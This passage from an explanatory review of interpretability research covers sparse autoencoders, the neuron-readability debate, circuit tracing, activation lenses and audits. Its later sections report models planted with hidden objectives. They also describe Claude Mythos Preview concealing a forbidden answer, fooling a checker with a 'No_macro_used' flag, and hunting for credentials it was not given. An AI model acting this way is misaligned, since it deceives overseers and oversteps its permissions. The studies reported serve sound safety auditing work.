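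Companies also tried to turn the features into a product. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes how Goodfire trained an autoencoder on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, labelled its features automatically and let users adjust them in a demonstration. Training the autoencoder on real chat logs produced the most useful features for a chatbot. Goodfire has since retired the demonstration.

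Outsiders can now examine many current open models this way. Neuronpedia lists autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and a set called Qwen Scope from Alibaba, the maker of Qwen.

### How faithful are the features?

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from its 16-million-entry autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. With a loss that large, an auditor could easily miss something. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has suggested that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional.

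The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it split into three, one of which responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. Nobody has a principled way to decide which dictionary is right, or to predict whether a larger one would split the features again.

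Even autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. About 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The rest may still describe something real, but it is hard to argue that each is a basic unit of the model if another run would have found different ones.

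Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with weights still at their random starting values. On common measures, including how well automatic labels predicted the features' activity, the results were often about as good as for trained models. This may be partly because text already has structure, which a random network largely preserves. For example, an autoencoder can find a feature for the number 500 from little more than the token itself. Some features from trained models clearly reflected learned computation, but average scores were a poor guide to whether an autoencoder had found any such features.

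*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions, because it ran a very large number of tests without correcting for chance. According to Méloux and colleagues, probes and several other interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. They want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative. For a sparse autoencoder, an obvious check is whether a random network would produce the same feature.

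### Were the neurons readable all along?

Sparse autoencoders are worth this trouble only if neurons are too tangled to read directly. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay that reopened the debate in October 2026, argues that neurons can mostly be read directly. Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view. In 2020 he and other researchers presented the cat-and-car neuron as an example of polysemanticity, and he later started the OpenAI project that could explain hardly any of GPT-2 XL's neurons.

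He now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car both have when seen from the right angle. According to IBTimes UK, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

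Cammarata's rival explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, is that a neuron branches out during training from what it already detects to related things, and then from those to others. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. In an example that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter thezvi, another neuron responded to "pr", to certain encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

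If superposition is the right explanation, a network that runs short of neurons should start to combine unrelated things that rarely occur together, whereas if recursive generalization is right, its neurons should become less specific. Cammarata tested this on InceptionV1, the image model that contained the cat-and-car neuron, by training versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The smaller versions had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one car neuron that covered many kinds of car.

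Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, and Cammarata attributes this to the model's design. After he added architectural improvements that have since become common, without changing the model's size or training data, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer to be easy to interpret.

Cammarata also rejects what had been the best direct evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread out into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He now says that no later part of the network recovers the feature from that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published example.

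This is a strong argument against the older evidence from image models. It is weaker for language models, because he has published less about them and a network trained on text has many more rare things to store.

### What the percentages count

The essay's figures for language models attracted the most attention. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used current AI tools to help him examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2019 model. He judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had explained only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons.

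Both figures are about the same model, but they measure different things. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron and then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose predictions scored above 0.7, enough to account for roughly half of the variation. A neuron could easily have one main meaning and still fail this test because the explanation was poor or its weaker activations followed another pattern. Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is important but overstated, warns against reading the figures as a like-for-like improvement.

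The largest figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba:

| What the pole does | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2% to 4% |

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In most current models a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them together, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function:

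$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

The SiLU is a smoothed version of the ReLU, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights. Since the second factor can be negative, the neuron can have large positive or large negative activations. A neuron that responds to one thing when positive and something quite different when negative therefore counts as two poles, each responding to one thing.

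Cammarata acknowledges how much the numbers depend on such choices. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the number of things it responds to depends on how weak an activation still counts. When he examined small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. *NeuronScope* (2026), by contrast, is a tool designed to find several meanings per neuron, by sorting the texts a neuron responds to into clusters of meaning. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a version of the tool without its refinement step produced about five clusters per neuron.

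Counting meanings is thus partly subjective. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper that Goodfire published in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this subjectivity by grouping a neuron's activations by function, based on which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons use them. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model with specialised feed-forward blocks like those of Kimi K3, most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

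They also found that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the specialised feed-forward blocks, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations, though small effects can still add up to something an auditor would care about.

The most useful part of the paper is its tests of written descriptions. Given a neuron's description, an AI judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text is rarely about the same subject. In a harder test, a model used only the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with these simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching off the neuron. AI agents also used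 the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. It makes "John" more likely in both cases, although it looks polysemantic if you consider only the subjects that activate it. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure doesn't measure how often a neuron adds unrelated concepts in different texts.

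Facts remained spread across many neurons, so Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons did represent something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Does reading each neuron explain the model?

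Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The results from Goodfire and from Shone and Dunlap partly address this objection, because they tie a neuron's meaning to its effects as well as to what a reader sees in a list of texts.

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. He doubts that knowing some of what each neuron does can guarantee a full understanding of what they do together. In an example from the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a real computation can involve hundreds of neurons at once.

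Cammarata expects the difficulty to shrink as researchers explain more of the network. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares the work to a crossword, in which every answer limits what the others can be. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which he finds easier to recognise. He thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than extracting a single vague concept such as deception, because deception probably consists of many smaller parts. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

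Hyperdimensional quotes him on a further change in his thinking, which brings him closer to Nanda than the argument over percentages suggests. He used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve". He now cares less about what a neuron responds to than about which signals it lets through to the rest of the network, and even an accurate list of labels can't provide that information.

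## Can the path from a prompt to an answer be traced?

Researchers find out which parts of a network produced an answer by changing a part while the network is running and checking whether the answer changes.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it correctly continued with "8". The model may have identified the animal as a spider and then recalled how many legs a spider has. But it could have produced the same output without identifying the animal, if "webs" and "legs" appeared near "8" often enough in its training text.

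### Copying an activation from one run to another

Activation patching is a simple way to test such explanations. Researchers write a second prompt that differs in one fact, such as "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is", which should lead to "6". They run this honey prompt and save its activations. They then run the web prompt, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes to "6", the copied activation carried information that determines the answer. Repeating this for every layer and token shows which tokens hold that information at each layer.

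Often a patch only moves the answer part of the way, so it helps to measure the change. Let $d$ be the score of "6" minus the score of "8". The effect of a patch is then

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{web}}}{d_{\text{honey}} - d_{\text{web}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it had the same effect as changing the whole prompt. If $d$ is -4 for the web prompt, 4 for the honey prompt and 2 after the patch, the effect is 0.75.

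A correlation would be much weaker evidence. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations, might detect "spider" perfectly even if no later part of the network used that information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such unused information to a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. Patching rules out this possibility because the two runs of the web prompt are identical except for the patch. Patching is also more specific than the ablations that Geva and colleagues used to study "Beats Music", because zeroing a block shows that the output depended on something in it, whereas a patch changes mainly what depends on the animal.

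Patching can still lead to a false explanation. Suppose a patch works at the last token in a late layer, and a researcher concludes that the activation there represents a bee. The model may have already computed the number by that layer, so the activation might represent only "6". The patch would work in either case. To distinguish them, the researcher could copy the same activation into a prompt that asks how many wings the animal has. The model should answer "4" if the activation represents a bee, but not if it represents only "6".

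A failed patch is ambiguous too, because the model may store the same information at several tokens and use another copy. Researchers also have to write a suitable pair of prompts first, so they can only test explanations they have already thought of.

### Drawing the route as a graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a method that needs no second prompt. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the parts of a model influenced one another on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the method on an 18-layer language model. The companion paper used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

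Because the feed-forward blocks are nonlinear and difficult to trace, Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of these blocks. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the vector it receives, it predicts what a feed-forward block would output. "Cross-layer" means that a feature active in one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer $m$ is

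$$\hat{y}_m = \sum_{\ell \le m} \sum_i a_i^{\ell}\, d_i^{\,\ell \to m}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ and $d_i^{\,\ell \to m}$ is the vector it contributes to layer $m$.

These predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt, researchers add back the difference between each block's real and predicted outputs to make the final answer match the original model's. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node, which has an influence but cannot be interpreted.

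The researchers also fix the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. The route from one feature to the next is then linear, and its strength is a simple product:

$$\text{influence}_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ combines the weights along the direct routes from $s$ to $t$. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* calculates these influences between features and includes the input tokens, the error nodes and the scores of possible answers. Software then prunes the graph, and researchers often group similar features by hand.

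If the model answers the question about webs in two steps, the graph should have strong edges from "spins" and "webs" to features for spiders, and from those features to "8". A shortcut would appear as strong edges that bypass the spider features. Both routes may exist, and the sizes of the edges show which contributed more. To check the graph, researchers turn the spider features down and the features for another animal up in the original model. If the two-step explanation is right, the answer should change to that animal's number of legs.

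The best-known finding from this work is about rhyme. Claude 3.5 Haiku received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model writes one token at a time, the researchers found features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

Many graphs are less informative. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, reports that about 25% of prompts gave satisfying insight. Anthropic wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. One gap arises because the method fixes the attention patterns. The graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why an attention head copied from one token rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later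 added explanations of attention to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Graphs are also harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output, according to the Knowledge Atlas notes.

### A replication on a known mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on a task that researchers had already partly reverse-engineered. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons in GPT-2 Small that lower the scores of years before the starting date and raise the scores of later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on this model. Its token accuracy was 59%, consistent with Anthropic's results, but this leaves a large gap between the replacement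 and the original model.

Goodfire used the graph to find clearly relevant features. One was most active just before the later years in passages full of dates, including a date in Roman numerals. But the features matched the known mechanism only loosely. The first feature mostly raised the scores of years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it could raise the score of 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another affected the scores only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like an entry in a table than a comparison. A third, which ranked 14th of 137 by influence, favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire had chosen the features from a single prompt, and using more prompts might have filtered out some irrelevant ones.

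One feature raised the scores of even numbers after odd starting years. It was also active at "and" in "pros and cons" and at "or" in "right or wrong". Goodfire's researchers suggested that it represents opposition in general. This may be true, but the graph would look the same if the feature had two unrelated uses.

An attribution graph's explanation could thus be false because a real feature is mislabeled. It could also describe the replacement model accurately but be false of the original model, which gets the answer in another way. The corrections guarantee the correct final answer, so that answer doesn't show that the explanation is true. Large error nodes indicate that the features miss much of the computation, and an intervention in the original model can show that an important edge is wrong. Goodfire's case study relied on calculated effects and did not include such an intervention.

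### Turning an activation into sentences

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary English.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this explanation and tries to produce the original activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close, while the reconstructor learns from the same examples. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the score is

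$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8 on reconstruction, where a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0.

An explanation can score well without being true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers produced garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be processing at the end of a piece of text. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. To look for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most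 of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

They then returned to the carrot couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, although the model had not yet written the second line. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house", and ran the reconstructor $R$ on both versions. They added the difference to the model's activation:

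$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When it was strong enough, the rabbit disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. It worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This supports the explanation, but the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and adjusted the activation to match, odd answers became more common. A random change of the same kind had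 less effect. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Natural language autoencoders are probably most useful for suggesting explanations that other methods can test. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the question, and that they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

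### How often are the sentences true?

The explanations often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a source that was not in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's accuracy as 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about people or other named things, and 24% for finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to focus on themes and to trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

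*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports a direct test of whether training corrects false explanations. The experimenters trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One began with ordinary summaries and the other with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims afterwards |
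|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Here a "plausible" claim is one that is true of the text. The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, though nearly everything the second one wrote was false. One reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. When the experimenters kept only the paragraph about the last token, the autoencoder still reached 0.67.

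These autoencoders were small and were trained on a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used for the same model, so their error rates are weak evidence about Claude. More importantly, a good reconstruction score is not evidence that the explanation is true. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder scored lower, at 0.61, but its claims were far more accurate.

The most worrying false explanation would be a believable claim about what the model is doing, such as that it suspects a trick. Readers can't check this against a text, as they can with a claim about the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the differences were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The verbaliser is also a language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.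 Its explanations need support from another method, or at least from an edit that changes the model's behaviour as predicted.

### Reading the words a model is disposed to produce

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, gives a ranked list of tokens instead of sentences. It builds on the logit lens, an older technique that uses the model's last matrix to convert an intermediate activation into words, much as Geva and colleagues did. The logit lens gives poor results in earlier layers because the activation still has many transformations ahead of it.

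The Jacobian lens estimates the average effect of those transformations. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to the activation at token $t$ would change the final layer's vector at that token and at every later token $t'$. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

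To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then convert the result into word probabilities in the usual way:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W$ is the model's last matrix and "norm" is a rescaling step. In any one text, an activation may make a word more likely for reasons peculiar to that text. After averaging, the top of the list contains the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later.

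The method gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for activations built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on the list just before the answer. They replaced the "Soccer" direction with the one for "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". To test whether J-space had a special role, they also derived a pattern for each concept without using the lens and split it into the part inside J-space and the remainder. The part inside J-space accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger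 remainder.

**Control.** Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" appeared on the list. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the list contained "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied sentence. A concept showed up less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned.

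**Silent reasoning.** On the question about webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from "8" to "6". This is good evidence for the two-step explanation, since a shortcut from "webs" to "8" would not depend on the spider direction. Across 50 similar questions, the swap made the expected new answer the most likely one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

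The "spider" direction might contain some of the direction for "8", a problem that can also arise in patching. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. The animal swap took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17%, so the model was using the animal before it had the number. For a calculation with two intermediate results, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in that order in Opus 4.5, and activation patching identified the same layers.

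The lens also showed Sonnet 4.5 planning a rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model had "fight" on its list before it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present on the list.

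### What happens without the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the J-space contributes overall by removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to produce, so that the test would affect its internal reasoning more than its output.

Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently. Even under the heaviest ablation, it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, recognising grammatical sentences and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its mathematics suffered much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

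The boundary between the two groups of tasks is still unclear. Anthropic says that recalling simple facts does not need the J-space, but the ablated model fell below Haiku on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

Anthropic invited outside comments on the work, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, in which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the J-space with the global workspace, their account of how the brain shares a small amount of selected information among many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues had estimated that the J-space contains about 25 active concepts at a time. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that this is too high because the lens reads out tokens, and several tokens may describe one object or scene. In a later test, the model read lists of unrelated words,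 and only about six of those words were present at once across all the layers, with one or two in any single layer.

Dehaene and Naccache also objected that the researchers had not shown all-or-none entry, in which a concept either gets into the workspace or stays out. The researchers then gave the model blends of two country names in different proportions. In early layers the activations varied with the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they settled sharply on one country. The commentary describes this as progress but not a full demonstration. It also notes that the J-space shares all its neurons with other information, so an ablation may remove more than the intended concepts.

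It is easy to read an unsupported explanation into a list of words. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, the concept often appeared anyway, along with "damn" and words related to failure. The researchers had not shown that the failure caused those words, which might instead be a reaction to the instruction, so the words don't establish that the model noticed its own lapse.

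Even an accurate word on the list may not affect the output. While Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared on the list whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer in the naming task, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The list alone would not have revealed this difference.

The lens can also miss information that the model is using. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break each line at about the right width, which requires some record of the line's length. No numbers appeared on the lens's list while it did this, and swapping the number directions did not move the line breaks. The numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model for the length outright.

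## Can looking inside show whether a model is safe to release?

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to find faults that nobody has described in advance. That is harder than tracing how a model counts a spider's legs, where the researchers already knew what to look for. To test whether interpretability can reveal such faults, researchers plant one in a model and ask people who don't know about it to investigate.

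### Hunting for a planted fault

Anthropic ran the best-known audit of this kind, which Amodei mentioned in his essay. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal its aim when questioned. The model also exploited errors that the documents described but training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits.

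Four teams investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches through the data. The fourth team had only black-box access and failed. But the training data included the documents about reward models, so the result doesn't show how much the three teams gained from looking inside the model.

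In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which let them run more than 11,000 audits. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they trained four versions of the model. They taught it the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained it not to confess in one of two ways. At the end of each audit the agent made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

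| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box methods. Each used another model to write a varied set of prompts, and without those prompts they did no better than ordinary chat. The five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The honesty direction did harm because models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on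 these false leads.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model had a bias against AI regulation, which the agent found in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. The autoencoder's active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. With each of two of the black-box tools, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 audits.

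Some audits failed because the agent used its tools poorly. It could have the model continue plain text, but it never did so in two thirds of the audits where it had no help with prompts. In a model that cheated on programming tests, an autoencoder found features for the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own, so real audits could be harder for every tool.

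Sheshadri and colleagues note, however, that in another set of auditing games, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Do deep methods beat simple ones?

When developers know what they are looking for, few methods detect it better than a simple probe. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of methods for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes trained directly on the activations were almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts that were not in their training data. Classifiers that used only sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on such prompts. One likely reason is that the autoencoder drops information the classifier could have used. As a result, the team moved much of its effort away from sparse autoencoders.

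Wu, Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark built on two of Google's small Gemma 2 models. It tests how well a method can detect a concept in text and how well it can steer a model to write about the concept. One of the simplest methods for detection takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't:

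$$d = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no concept}]$$

This difference in averages was among the best detectors. For steering, nothing worked better than asking for the concept in the prompt. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that the comparison in *AxBench* had used the wrong features. A feature that is active when a concept appears in the input often has little effect on the output, and few features are good at both detecting a concept and steering the output. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to methods trained on labelled examples. This answers the part of *AxBench* about steering with features, but it doesn't give a reason to steer a model when a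 prompt would do the same job.

Sparse autoencoders still have one advantage after these comparisons, which is that they need no labels. A probe for harmful intent needs examples of it, but an autoencoder may contain a feature that nobody thought to look for, and in an audit that could matter more than accuracy. The comparisons were one reason researchers started to judge methods by their usefulness on a specific task, as Google DeepMind's team did later in 2025.

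### What Anthropic found inside Mythos Preview

Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners, is the most detailed public example of a developer examining a model's internals before release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), researchers chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking and measured their activation on samples of the model's training transcripts. They flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones.

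In one transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be graded on. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without the tool to do so. A feature for guilt and shame was active while the model considered emptying the files instead, which it then did.

Anthropic also examined a few cases in which early versions of the model covered up what they had done. In one case, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted the answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once it had the answer. The model therefore probably found the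 answer by accident and then concealed this deliberately. Its written reasoning had already revealed the concealment, so the internal evidence mainly helped to show that the search was an accident.

Internal evidence was more useful when the model wrote nothing incriminating. In one case, a user had forbidden macros, but the model used them anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. Its text never mentioned a grader, but an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in English, produced phrases about signalling compliance to a checker. Anthropic did not test whether this awareness of a grader caused the behaviour, and verbalisers can invent details. In a similar case, the autoencoder had no feature for awareness of a grader, which Anthropic attributes to the autoencoder's limits.

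Even an accurate label may not predict what a feature does. In one session, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Turning the feature down reduced the searching, and the model continued by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model more often declined to continue. A developer who suppressed every feature with a worrying label could therefore remove some of the signals that make a model stop.

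Anthropic's researchers had trouble finding out why training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. They could not link the changes to particular internal representations, but in some cases they found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases.

### Why training against a probe can ruin it

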